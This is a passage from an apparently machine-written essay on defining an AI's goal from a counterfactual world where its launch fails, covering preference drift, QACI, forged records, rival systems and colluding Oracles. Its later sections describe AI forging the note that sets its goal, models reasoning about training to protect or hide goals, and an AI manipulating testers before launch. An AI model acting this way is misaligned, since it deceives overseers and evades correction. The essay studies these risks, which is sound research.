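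This seems a better remedy than the realism factor for an AI that reasons with an explicit causal model, because nobody has to decide in advance which worlds are realistic. A system that only predicts what it would observe next can't use it, because it may have no way to suppose an event without also inferring what would explain it. The remedy also doesn't calm the staff, who see the failure and will try to explain it no matter how the AI does its calculation.

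### How rare the failure should be

Christiano's practical advice was to condition on reasonably likely events and avoid extremely unlikely ones. If the event has probability ε = 0.01, a sceptical hypothesis with prior probability δ = 10⁻⁹ rises only to about one in ten million, so the staff have no reason to suspect anything but bad luck. The drawback is that one launch in a hundred fails.

How much harm those failures do depends on how long the AI has to stay off. If people need an hour to write their note, a 1 percent chance of that wait amounts to an average delay of 36 seconds. If they need ten years, the average delay is about five weeks, compared with five minutes at ε = 10⁻⁶. If they need 300 years, the average delay is three years, which somebody who expects the AI to save many lives each year will consider a serious loss. Nielsen and Ninomiya made a similar estimate for their card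 game. They valued the collider at 3.3 billion Swiss francs, so a five-in-a-million chance of closing it cost about 17,000 francs on average. A 1 percent chance would have cost 33 million.

A rough calculation shows how to balance this cost against the risk of a distorted goal. Let C be the cost of a failed start, and H the harm if the AI took its goal entirely from a sceptical world. When ε is much larger than δ, the expected total is approximately

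εC + (δ/ε)H,

which is lowest at ε = √(δH/C). With δ = 10⁻⁹ and H equal to C, the best ε is about one in 30,000. But a powerful AI with a senseless goal is surely much worse than a late start. If it is 10,000 times worse, the best ε is about one in 300.

This calculation leaves out the staff, who are likely to lose confidence in their models well before the AI has reason to. If people start looking for strange explanations when an event's probability is around one in a thousand, ε should stay above that. A value between one in a thousand and one in a hundred seems about right, which supports Christiano's advice. A much smaller ε helps little, because lowering it from one in a hundred to one in a million reduces the expected loss by less than 1 percent of the loss from a failed start.

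An event that is rare in any one decision can also become routine for a person who oversees many decisions. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay from Christiano's blog, an automated system does what it predicts a person would tell it to do, and consults the person in about 0.001 percent of cases. Christiano argues against reducing this to zero because the system may need examples to learn from, and somebody who steps in once a century may have forgotten what to do. But one person can oversee thousands of machines, and if these together make 100,000 decisions a day, that person answers about one question a day.

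A launch happens only once, so it offers no such practice. The designers could rehearse by sending signals to a harmless program through the same kind of wire until everyone had seen a few failures and written a few notes. At ε = 0.01, a few hundred rehearsals would produce several failures, but at ε = 10⁻⁶ the staff would almost certainly never see one.

The remaining argument for a tiny ε is that a laboratory might refuse to accept even a 1 percent chance of going without its AI. But such a laboratory probably wouldn't leave the AI off after a failure either, in which case no value of ε would produce a world without the AI.

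## How the two worlds drift apart with time

Suppose the laboratory leaves the AI off after a failed start. For the first minute, its world is almost identical to the one where the AI runs, with the same people in the building remembering the same past. But the particles in the two worlds are already arranged slightly differently, and Armstrong and Levinstein point out that these differences compound with time. If a displacement doubled every day, one the width of an atom would grow to a meter in about five weeks and to a thousand kilometers in less than eight weeks.

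Chaotic processes such as the weather magnify small differences, and people's decisions depend on the weather, chance meetings and what they had for breakfast. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, a fickle voter's breakfast could lead to Alice winning a close election in the actual world and her rival Bob winning it in the counterfactual one, even though the AI's goal had nothing to do with politics. A few years later, the two worlds might have different laws.

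### Which differences matter

Most of the differences don't matter, such as whether the atoms of the US president sit slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been. Coarse-graining compares worlds only on chosen features and treats them as the same if they match on all of those features. A measure of impact needs billions of features, but a definition of the AI's goal needs only the text of the note. Two counterfactual worlds with the same note therefore count as the same when defining the goal, even if they have different weather and different presidents.

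The election is harder to ignore. Its result counts as low impact because the AI hardly changed the probabilities. But if people would write u under Alice's government and v under Bob's, the AI has to weight u and v by each candidate's chances in the counterfactual election, because it can't find out who would have won.

In the earlier example, finding out the answer before acting raised the expected score from 7 to 10.6. The AI can do this if the answer depends on the shared history, which it may be able to learn from old diaries. But it can't learn from them who would have won a vote that depended on one breakfast. In that case, it would have to use the compromise plan, which scores 8. Drift can therefore make the goal vaguer even if everyone's judgment stays as good as before.

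Chance differences at least have no preferred direction, while the effects of the AI's own work do. Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures of impact is how much randomly sampled information about the world, perhaps 50 years later, it would take to tell whether the AI had been on. They compare this to a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no record and so probably had very little impact. An AI that carries out people's considered wishes would be obvious from a few facts. The people living with it may be healthier and richer than the counterfactual humans, so a note about how to share out scarce medicine may be of little use to them.

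### When the people are no longer the same

A child's genes depend on which sperm reaches the egg, and a moment's delay can change which one does. Once the disturbance from the failed signal has spread, almost every conception in the counterfactual world produces a different child than in the actual world. The first of these children are born within about a year and can vote 18 years later. After 120 years, practically nobody alive in one world ever existed in the other, so the AI would be serving one population according to the wishes of another.

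For the first generation, the new children would have the same parents, schools and languages as the ones they replace, so the two groups would probably be about as similar as children born in consecutive years. Differences in institutions are a greater worry, because a constitution or a ruling party can shape what people value for a century, and a narrow vote or an early death can decide which one a country gets. The more time passes after the chance event, the less reason we have to accept the counterfactual humans' judgment as our own.

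The counterfactual humans also have to manage without the AI's help. They might build another AI during the wait, or die out in a disaster the first one would have prevented. Suppose the chance of extinction is 0.1 percent a year. Over an hour this is negligible, but over 300 years it adds up to about 26 percent, and in those worlds nobody is left to write the note.

The definition then has a gap, because the probabilities of u and v in the formula for scoring policies add up to 0.74 instead of 1. If the AI counts the missing 26 percent as zero, every policy's score shrinks by the same factor, and the AI behaves as though it had considered only the worlds where people survived. This favors goals that go along with survival. Suppose half of the possible societies are heading towards u and half towards v, and those heading towards v take more risks, so half of them die out while all the others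 survive. The AI would give u a weight of two thirds. Survival may be a sign of good judgment, but a society might also survive through luck or a harsh government.

A simple remedy is for the staff to write a provisional note in the first hour and for people to revise it as they learn more. The AI would use the last version written before the deadline, so its goal would still be defined if a disaster cut the deliberation short.

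### How long people should deliberate

If people had only an hour to write the note, the two worlds would stay alike, but the note would come from a few engineers who had just watched a launch fail. In a year, they could consult many people, nearly all of whom would also exist in the actual world. A century would leave time to settle hard moral questions, but most of the people settling them would not exist in the actual world.

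More time helps if people use it to learn, but they also change in other ways. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts serving people's better-informed wishes as a partial solution when their basic preferences stay the same and only their knowledge improves. It leaves open what an AI should do when even informed preferences change, whether through drift, choice or a transforming experience. A century of deliberation would involve all of these, and the final note would not show which changes came from learning.

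Stopping early has its own danger. Carroll and colleagues (2024), in their work on influenceable rewards, describe Bob, whose AI can expose him to conspiracy theories. At first Bob rates each exposure at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist he rates it at +100. An AI that maximizes his satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because it loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each of the next two.

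An AI that always follows Bob's initial preferences leaves him alone if he starts out with no interest in conspiracies. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one, and converts him back if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. A note written in the first hour carries the same risk for a whole society, because the AI would keep enforcing the opinions people held on the day it was launched.

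One way to avoid lock-in is to judge each moment by the preferences people would have had then without the AI, a rule discussed by Carroll and colleagues. People in the blocked world would keep revising the note, and the AI would judge events in its tenth year by the version from their tenth year. Early decisions would then depend on people who are still much like us, though the case of the reluctant poet is a problem for this rule too. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which preferences count, and found that each either risked encouraging unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical. They also concede that it is hard to say what "no action" means for a real system. The present proposal has an advantage here, because a blocked start signal gives that phrase a definite meaning.

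Different questions probably need different lengths of deliberation. People could settle how to run a hospital within days, and a mistake would be easy to correct. The case for waiting decades is strongest for irreversible decisions, such as what to do with other planets. The first note could include separate deadlines for the two kinds of question, and an instruction for the AI to keep options open on the irreversible decisions in the meantime.

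### Estimating what people would have wanted

Research on recommender systems, which choose the videos or articles people see, gives some idea of how well an AI could predict the drift. A system that maximizes long-term use can increase it by shifting people's tastes towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) aims to detect such shifts before a system is deployed, which requires estimating how tastes would have changed without the system.

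Ideally, the researchers would have compared each user with a version of that user who could see and process everything available, with no recommender selecting for them. Nobody has data on such people, so the researchers approximated this with a recommender that picks items at random. They call the preference changes that occur under it *natural preference shifts*.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. They simulated 10,000 histories of ten choices each and used three quarters of them to train a neural network to infer a user's preferences at each step from what the user had seen and chosen so far. They then ran the network forward to predict how preferences would develop under recommenders that had not produced the training data. For 1,000 users with a random recommender, the predictions looked similar to how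 their preferences actually developed.

They also trained recommenders with different aims. One maximized immediate engagement, a second maximized engagement over the whole period, and a third optimized over the same period but also had to choose items that suited users' initial and natural preferences. The table shows the average scores, by three standards, of the items users chose in 1,000 simulated histories.

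| Recommender | By users' preferences at the time | By their initial preferences | By their natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with all three standards | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender scores best when judged by the users it has changed and worst when judged by the users as they would have been without its influence. The third gets about 30 percent less engagement than the second but does far better by the other two standards.

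These scores come from the true rules governing the simulated users. The learned network also ranked the penalized system above the unpenalized one, but it greatly overestimated the unpenalized system's score by natural preferences, at 2.05 instead of the true −1.09. A designer who relied on this estimate would have picked the better system but believed that the worse one was fairly harmless.

The simulation was also designed to reward manipulation, since users with certain tastes chose more predictably. The network's designers had to assume how preferences lead to choices, though moderate errors in that assumption had little effect. Carroll and colleagues expect real preferences to depend on people's beliefs about the world as well as on the content they see, and learning such preferences might take much more data.

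A random recommender also has some influence, because it still decides what people see. Farquhar and colleagues found that their simulated users' preferences drifted even when the choices were random. They suggest forecasting the natural change directly where designers know how people tend to develop and, as a last resort, holding preferences at their starting point. Kanwal and Tran would cap influence relative to their baseline, both in total and at each step. They add that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development. A teenager's tastes, for instance, would change a great deal in a few years regardless of any recommendations.

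Real data can show what happened before and after a recommender arrived. The book site Goodreads ran without a recommender for its first four or five years, then introduced one in 2011. *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time* (2025) found no clear change around that date in how diverse or predictable people's reading was. The variety of genres did fall gradually after 2012, but the data could not show whether recommendations caused this. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a model of choices on Netflix to simulate what viewers would watch from a different catalog, and separates demand for a title from the effect of recommending it. The model can help estimate what people would watch on a given evening, but that is far from a forecast of what they would value in 50 years.

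Some theoretical models suggest that drift might partly correct itself. In a simulation in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a user with an innate opinion of −1 receives only content with an opinion of 1. A user who consumes it at a constant rate drifts the furthest, while one who gradually stops returns to −1. A user who cuts back only when the drift becomes too large ends each period within 0.1 of the innate opinion. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) applies this idea to social networks and cites psychological work on people returning to a baseline after temporary changes. But these models assume that everyone has an innate opinion to return to. A child born 50 years after a failed launch has no earlier opinions to return to, and will learn some of its opinions from the society it grows up in.

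None of this work tests a prediction about a whole society over decades. The work gives some support to estimates that cover only a short wait, when most of what shapes people's preferences is still the same in both worlds.

### Many short deliberations instead of one long one

A long deliberation drifts because it takes place in one continuous world. In *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan*, Leake tries to avoid this by returning to the same moment for every step of the deliberation, a method called *question-answer counterfactual intervals*, or QACI. Orthogonal, the research organization that developed QACI, described it as its best candidate for a goal written entirely in mathematics.

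Before anyone launches the AI, a computer fills a very large file, which Leake calls the question, with random data. A person reads the file and has about a week to save an answer. The real file contains only noise, but the AI's goal depends on what the person would have saved if it had contained a message, such as a request for a good way of scoring the AI's possible actions. The AI starts only after the week ends, so it can't influence the real person during that time.

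QACI inserts a message into the past instead of removing the AI, as the blocked signal does. In QACI, nobody sees a launch fail, because nobody has tried to launch anything during that week. However, a person who opens a supposedly random file and finds a readable request can tell at once that they are in the hypothetical. Leake expects that people who understand the plan well enough will cooperate anyway.

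### Finding the file and replacing it

Because the goal is a mathematical formula, it cannot just refer to "the file on that computer". Instead, it searches a vast range of possible universes, each described by a program, for the file's exact sequence of bits. A long random sequence is unlikely to appear elsewhere by chance. Other large records, one from before the question and one from after it, help to identify our universe. Leake suggests using a copy of Wikipedia.

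In Leake and Persson's mathematical version, one program splits a state of the world into the file and everything else, and a second program puts the world back together with a different file of the same length. Many pairs of programs can do this, so the formula gives more weight to pairs that are simple and fast, and that produce an altered world with much the same past as the original.

The formula then follows the altered world forward and looks for an answer. A valid answer begins with a signature, a long code calculated from the answer and the question. Calculating it takes a lot of computation, to make it hard for the search programs to invent answers of their own. If several answers match, the formula picks those closest in time. No computer could complete this search, so the AI has to make good guesses about the result, as in Christiano's definition.

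*qaci the problem of blob location* observes that if the file came from quantum randomness, replacing it might amount to finding another branch of a quantum universe where the bits came out differently. The message would then be a chance event like the blocked signal, but an extremely improbable one. A one-gigabyte file has 8 billion bits, so the chance of it containing a given message is about one in 10 to the power of 2.4 billion. An AI that conditioned on such an event would conclude that almost any other explanation was more likely than chance. Leake and Persson's formula avoids this by substituting the file directly, which is closer to an intervention.

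### Passing notes from week to week

A week is not long enough to work out what a powerful AI should do, so Leake lets the person's answer contain another question. The person can write up their progress and ask for the formula to be run again with that write-up as the new message. In the new run, the same person opens the file on the same day, reads the notes and continues. Eventually one answer gives a final scoring rule for the AI's actions.

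Getting 300 years of thought this way takes about 15,650 of these weeks. The only new people who would not otherwise have existed are any children conceived in the last week, and no institution has time to change. The chance of extinction also does not accumulate across weeks, because each week begins on the same day.

But a long chain can easily break. Leake considers what happens if a truck hits the person during one of the weeks. If each week had a one in a thousand chance of producing no usable answer, a chain of 15,650 weeks would have about one chance in six million of reaching the end. Leake proposes asking several versions of each question and letting later versions of the person compare the answers. If every step had three independent attempts and needed only one to succeed, the chain would reach the end 99.998 percent of the time.

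Chaos helps with accidents. A slightly different message changes the timing of everything the person does that week, so a truck that hits them in one version will probably miss them in the others. Chaos does not help with mistakes the person would make every time. A bad idea that seems convincing in one version will seem convincing in all of them, and it could pass from note to note until it dominates the final answer, so the values in the notes can drift even though the world around them does not.

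Some kinds of reflection also need more than a week. Nobody can raise a child in that time or see how a new law works out over ten years, and the person starts each week with only the file from earlier ones. QACI is therefore better suited to mathematics and philosophy than to learning from experience. Leake replies that a sensible person would ask for a world in which people can go on reflecting and choosing for themselves, rather than try to settle every detail of the future.

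### Forged records

The main objection is that the formula may find the wrong file. *qaci the problem of blob location* separates accidental errors, which mostly produce garbled results, from deliberate forgeries. An AI, or a distant alien civilization, might fill its part of the universe with fake questions and answers that are very easy for the formula to find. If a billion fakes each had a thousandth of the weight of the real record, together they would outweigh it a million to one. Even the AI meant to follow the answer might do this, to give itself an easier goal.

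QACI deals with that last case by requiring the answer to come after the question and before the first instance of the AI, which excludes anything the AI writes. Taking the matches closest in time also excludes many forgeries by others. To limit the damage from the remaining forgeries, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* caps the score that any match can give an action, so that a forgery cannot win by returning an enormous number. Leake and Persson also consider replacing the average of the scores with a bargaining rule that gives less power to threats.

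These measures seem adequate against an AI that starts later in the same laboratory, but less so against a forger who can fake the whole sequence of question, answer and launch. Leake lists as an open problem whether a hostile alien superintelligence could forge any record people might create. The blocked-signal proposal avoids this problem only while it relies on the AI's ordinary understanding of which laboratory and which note its designers mean. A version written as a formula would also have to find the right note among all possible universes.

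Leake also lists as an open problem that somebody might launch a dangerous AI during the interval. This is much less likely in a week than in a century, but a long chain repeats that week thousands of times.

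## Other AI systems in the counterfactual world

A blocked wire stops one machine but does not affect the team that built it, competing laboratories or the AI models that people already use. The counterfactual world therefore lacks only that particular AI, and any other system there may influence the note that gives this AI its goal.

### The same team tries again

After a failed launch, the staff still have a finished system, and the fault looks trivial. Their obvious next step is to send the signal again, which will almost certainly work.

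The copy that starts this way runs in the world whose note counts. It knows that the first signal failed, and the note is an ordinary sheet of paper in the next room. If its goal is whatever people write after the first signal fails, it can change its goal by changing what they write. It then has the same reason to forge an easy goal as an AI that obeys the paper in front of it. The AI in the actual world would correctly predict the forgery and obey the forged note.

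The team could give every attempt its own chance event. The copy would then take its goal from a world where the second attempt had failed too, so forging the note would not change its own goal. But the first AI would still take its goal from people who have the copy running beside them. The copy's goal would depend on a world where the team tries a third time, and so on until the team gives up. If the team never gives up, these definitions allow almost any goal g, because if every copy pursues g and persuades people to write g, each copy is pursuing the goal people would have written without it.

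A team that distrusts the failed system might install a different one. If the replacement is safe, the team could have used it in the first place. If it is unsafe, the first AI takes its goal from a world that the replacement may have wrecked. A safe replacement might not be ready for another year, and the first AI would be useful until then, but this only partly answers the objection, and only if people finish their note before the replacement starts.

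### Rivals a few months behind

Even if the team leaves its machine off, others are working on similar ones. One measure of how quickly the rest of the field catches up is the lag of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

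The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights became public on November 4. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

These figures show that a few months after a company releases a leading model, anyone with enough hardware can run one that scores as well. They do not show how soon a rival to the blocked AI would appear. A competing laboratory's closed model could be much closer than any open one. But Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An AI is still private on its launch day, so its lead over any downloadable model is probably longer than 93 days. Followers can also study a leading model once it is on sale, which they could not do if it never started. A high score on such an index does not mean that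 a model could take control of anything.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has also estimated how much the field slows down when one system is late. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The group estimates that this pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks that this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

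This is a model's output about one late training run. An AI that never starts is a bigger loss, especially if it would have done research itself. Lifland's figures for waiting periods are closer to that case. If each new model had to wait 14 days before anyone used it for AI research, that research would be fully automated about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians, and Lifland says the uncertainty is high for the longer wait.

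All of this suggests that the counterfactual humans would have weeks or months before a comparable system appeared, which is enough time to write a careful note but not to decide what humanity should do over the next thousand years.

### People who already use AI

The chance event also leaves in place every model released before the launch. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to UN News (2026). The staff of an AI laboratory are surely among them, and if they have a week to write an important document, many will ask a chatbot to help.

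Some of this influence is harmless or even welcome. The actual staff use the same models, so a world where nobody had used them would be a worse guide to what the staff want. People also learn from these systems, as they do from books and colleagues.

One model can push a great many people in the same direction, whereas many of the errors made by different advisers would cancel out. OpenAI alone reports more than a billion active users across its products, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If one company's models even slightly favored a particular answer to a moral question, that bias could appear in the note however many people the staff consulted.

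AI use is still uneven, which helps a little. Microsoft estimates that 18.8 percent of the world's working-age people used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to *微软报告* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The average was 28.8 percent in the global North and 16.2 percent in the global South. A note based on a worldwide consultation would therefore draw on the views of many people who don't use AI themselves, while a note from the laboratory would draw on hardly any.

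The staff could agree to write without AI, but a chatbot could already have shaped the opinions that go into the text.

### When another system controls the answer

In the worst case, another AI system takes control of the counterfactual world before people finish the note. That system could write the note itself, and the actual AI would then pursue that system's goals in the actual world, which the system never reached.

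An AI in the counterfactual world might have no reason to influence the note. Nobody in that world needs the note any more, and the AI may not care what another AI does in a different world. But it could still affect the note unintentionally, because frightened people might write whatever they thought it wanted to read. It might also influence the note deliberately, because it cares about what happens in other worlds or hopes the actual AI will do something for it in return, even though the two cannot communicate.

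The risk depends heavily on how long people take. Suppose systems that would take control appear at a constant rate of 0.5 a year. The chance that none appears within t years is then

P(none) = e^(−0.5t).

The chance of none is about 99 percent over a week and 61 percent over a year, but under 1 percent over ten years. Nobody knows the real rate. At a tenth of the rate assumed here, the chance would be 61 percent over ten years, but still less than one in a million over 300 years.

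A constant rate also spreads the danger too evenly over time. If the nearest rival is three months behind, the danger is small in the first week and large in the fourth month. A short wait is then even safer than the formula implies, provided the team really is ahead.

Suppose that people left to themselves would write u, that any system in control would write w, and that no plan serves both. Both goals are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the AI can fully achieve either. It pursues u as long as the chance that no system has taken control is above one half. If systems take control at a rate of 0.5 a year, that chance falls to one half after about 17 months. If people need two years to write their note, the actual AI pursues w, even though it has predicted everything correctly. If different systems would write different goals, the remaining probability is split among those goals, so the AI pursues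 u for longer.

In the comments under *Simplified explanation of stratification*, the AI researcher David Krueger suggested a way to tell an AI that helps people learn what they want from one that manipulates them. He supposed that without the AI's interference, people's beliefs about what they want would gradually settle on some answer. An action counts as helping if it makes people more confident of that answer at a given moment than they would have been had the AI done nothing.

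Krueger pointed out a practical problem with his own proposal: it excludes only the AI's own influence on the answer, not that of other agents. For example, if a rival's chatbot is slowly converting everyone to w, people will eventually believe w even if this AI does nothing, so speeding up the conversion would count as helping. Krueger concluded that a richer set of counterfactuals was needed, including one where humans continue to exist indefinitely, because his formula is undefined once no humans are left to hold beliefs.

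The blocked signal has the same limitation. It removes this AI's influence and treats everybody else's as part of how the world is.

### Oracles that learn from one another

Several AI systems can defeat a safeguard that works for one. Counterfactual Oracles, for example, learn only from answers that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule out asking a second Oracle the same question after the first Oracle's answer is erased, and their example of company profits shows how much difference this restriction makes.

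Suppose a company will earn 6 if nobody sees a forecast, and 4.2 plus 0.6 times the forecast if people do see one. Two Oracles each have a one in a hundred chance of erasure, and people consult the second only when an erasure hides the first one's answer. Let E₁ and E₂ be the two erasures. The second Oracle earns a reward only when both happen, so it learns to answer 6. When E₁ happens, people will read that 6 in 99 cases out of 100, and the company will earn 7.8. Therefore

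E(F | E₁) = 0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6 ≈ 7.78

E(F | E₁, E₂) = 6.

The first Oracle therefore answers 7.78, not the 6 the users want. With a third Oracle in reserve, the first would answer 8.86. If people could always turn to another Oracle, its answer would approach 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that training on unread answers was supposed to prevent.

A second Oracle does not always do harm. If someone will succeed unless a forecast tells them they will fail, both Oracles predict success. The damage depends on how strongly people react to the forecasts they read.

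This can happen even if everyone follows the rule about second questions. Suppose ten investment firms each build a counterfactual Oracle to forecast the same company's profit, and each uses its own random draws. When one firm's answer is erased, there is a 91 percent chance that investors can read all nine others. The chance that all nine are missing is one in 10¹⁸, so in practice no Oracle ever gets data on what happens without any forecasts.

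If investors react to the average forecast and every Oracle starts by answering 6, profits will be about 7.8 when any one Oracle's answer is erased, and each Oracle will raise its answer to match. Profits then rise to about 8.9, then 9.5, and eventually approach 10.5. Together the Oracles produce a self-fulfilling forecast, even though each learns only from cases where nobody read its own answer and gains nothing by influencing investors. If all ten firms used the same random draw, their answers would all be erased together one time in a hundred, and every Oracle would learn to answer 6.

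If ten laboratories each ran an AI with a separate wire, each AI would take its goal from a world where its own signal failed and the other nine AIs were running.

Checking each system separately doesn't solve this. Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider Oracles restricted to answers too short to be dangerous. If the designers trust any five-bit message, they might ask one Oracle for the first half of a ten-bit answer and another for the second half. Each Oracle chooses among 32 harmless messages, but together they choose among 1,024, some of which may be dangerous. The Oracles could collude if the second one runs before the first has received its reward. Similarly, several chatbots that each have a negligible effect on people's values could have a large effect together.

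### Two systems that plan the same act

Work on reduced impact faces a related objection. A reduced-impact AI has to keep the actual world close to the world where its signal failed. Suppose that if the signal fails, the team will start a similar AI three months later. Either AI could build a device that does something terrible four months after the original launch date. At that point the two worlds look much the same, because one of the AIs has built the device in each, so by this measure the first AI has had almost no impact.

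One reply is to compare the worlds earlier. In the second month, only one of them contains a half-built device, so the first AI's impact should be visible. This comparison fails if the device is too small to affect the features that the measure tracks.

The impact penalty is meant to protect people when an AI's aims turn out to be worse than its designers thought, so it should not depend on either AI's aims being good. So such a device matters even though an AI that only filters spam presumably would not want one.

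The plan is simpler when the blocked world supplies a goal instead of a baseline. The second AI only has to write "build the device" in the note, and the first AI will follow that instruction. This works only if the second AI starts before the note's deadline. If people finish the note in a week and the second AI starts after three months, the first AI will ignore anything it writes.

### Keeping other systems out

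The simplest precaution is for the team to promise, before the launch, to leave the AI off until the note is finished. This promise is part of the shared history, so it also exists in the counterfactual world. A team could probably keep it for a week. Over three months, though, open-weight models might catch up with everything the team sells, and the argument for breaking the promise would become stronger every day.

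The promise also doesn't bind anyone else. Lifland argues that making the risks from advanced AI very small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires international coordination because the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Decades of deliberation without new AI systems would need a similar agreement. Either it would have to be in force before the launch, or the counterfactual humans would have to negotiate it after their AI failed to start.

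A short wait needs much less cooperation. Leake's QACI builds a long deliberation out of short waits by repeatedly returning to the same week. Every repetition starts on the same day, with every rival at the same stage of its work, so the repetitions do not carry independent risks of a dangerous new system. If no laboratory is within a month of finishing on that day, hardly any repetition will contain a new system. With an independent 1 percent risk in each repetition, a chain of 15,650 weeks would be practically certain to include one. Choosing a safe week therefore matters more than keeping the number of repetitions low.

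Another repair is to let one random event decide for everybody. Suppose ten laboratories each have a wire that fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is

(1/100)¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰.

If all ten AI systems had launched together once a second since the Big Bang, there would be less than a 1 percent chance that all ten signals had ever been blocked at once. Supposing that they were all blocked would distort the AI's beliefs far more than supposing that one was. If one public random draw controls all ten signals, the chance that all are blocked is one in a hundred again.

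The laboratories would have to agree to a shared draw, and each would have a reason to keep a private way around it. If nine join and one does not, the counterfactual world contains the tenth laboratory's AI, with no competitors. A shared draw also works only on systems that have not started yet. An event that also shut down existing models would leave a billion people without a tool they use every week, and the note would be written during that disruption. Models with public weights could not be shut down, because copies are on computers all over the world.

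Designers could try to avoid all these arrangements by defining the counterfactual world as one where nobody builds AI. But they would then have to say why nobody does. Conditioning on ten years without a new system, for example, selects unusual societies. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the world is heading for a war, a dictatorship or a strict treaty that would certainly prevent new AI. In the other 99 percent of cases, the earlier rate of 0.5 a year gives a 0.67 percent chance that no system appears. The probability of the unusual society, given that there is no new AI, is

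0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0067) ≈ 0.60.

Most of the goal now comes from a society that was very unlikely beforehand. It might be a dictatorship or an admirable society that agreed on a treaty, since both can meet the condition.

Intervening instead of conditioning would keep the probability of the unusual society at 1 percent. But in the remaining worlds, one AI project after another would fail for ten years without any apparent cause, and people would soon suspect sabotage or something stranger.

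Starting the counterfactual world before November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, would remove most people's experience of chatbots, along with everything else the two worlds have shared since then. The people writing the note would then know very little about the kind of machine they were instructing. Removing more AI from the counterfactual world makes its people less like those the actual AI is supposed to serve.

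A more modest rule leaves the counterfactual world as it is but limits which answer the AI can use. People keep revising a provisional note, as they would to guard against a disaster, and the AI uses the last version from before any other comparable system started. If such systems start at the illustrative rate of 0.5 a year, people would have two years on average, but less than 17 months in half of the cases. Somebody has to define "comparable", and a laboratory might run such a system in secret. The rule also doesn't address older models. Combined with a deadline of a few weeks, it still seems the best of these repairs, because it doesn't depend on rivals' cooperation and keeps the people writing the note recognizably like us.

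## Influence through the history the two worlds share

A blocked signal keeps the AI from acting after its launch, but the two worlds share everything that happened before the launch. If the AI persuaded a tester of some opinion in March, the tester still holds it when the signal fails in June. The AI can also affect people before it acts, because its designers study it and form expectations about how it will behave. After a failed launch, people still have its code and can work out what it would have done. In all these cases, the note that sets the AI's goal can depend on the AI itself.

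### Acting before the launch

By the time a company releases a model, many people have already read what it writes. Training adjusts the model according to the quality of its outputs, testers question it, and staff use it. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with pre-release versions in a July 2026 assessment listed in its *Scheming research*. An event that stops only the release leaves months of such contact in the shared history.

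A model can also think about what its behavior during this period will lead to. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports on standard tests that Apollo ran on GLM-5.3. The tests did not mention training or future models and were not meant to raise the subject, but GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that developers might train later models on its outputs. In some cases it reasoned that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. Højmark and Newman call this *update-aware reasoning*.

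GLM-5.3 appeared to believe that it was protecting the goals its developers intended. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and avoid having those goals changed. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit of reasoning this way came from reinforcement learning, in which models learn to reason at length about how to earn reward.

*Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a similar case. In one training task, Claude Fable 5.2 knew the published answer was wrong but suspected the answer key would reward it. It reasoned that training would punish an honest answer relative to the expected one. N8 Programs calls such cases "sparks of scheming", which are too disjointed or harmless to count as scheming proper.

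These models reasoned about how training would shape a model, not about how to change what people want. But an AI that expected to get its goal from people after a failed launch would have a similar reason to shape those people. It might do excellent work on tasks that favor v and make u look difficult, and testers would see only that it was better at some things than others. Reading its reasoning might not reveal the plan. OpenAI found that by the end of reinforcement learning, the model's reasoning about tests and rewards was so elaborate in some scenarios that it was hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

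The chance event therefore has to come before the AI can act with people's later answer in mind. Nobody knows exactly when in training a model gains this ability, so the safest point is before training starts. Whether training goes ahead must also depend on the random number. If the laboratory records the number before training but consults it only on launch day, the model trains in both worlds and influences people in both.

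This makes a failure cheaper in one respect, since the laboratory hasn't yet paid for the training. But the counterfactual humans won't have seen the finished model, so they will know less about what they are instructing. If training takes six months and people write their note in the first few weeks, the note will also be about five months old when the AI starts.

Earlier models remain a problem even then. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behavior developers choose for today's models will strongly influence later, more powerful models, though developers present their guidelines as provisional. Suppose a model spent a year persuading users of v, and a new AI inherits its leaning towards v. Canceling the new AI's training would not undo the earlier model's persuasion.

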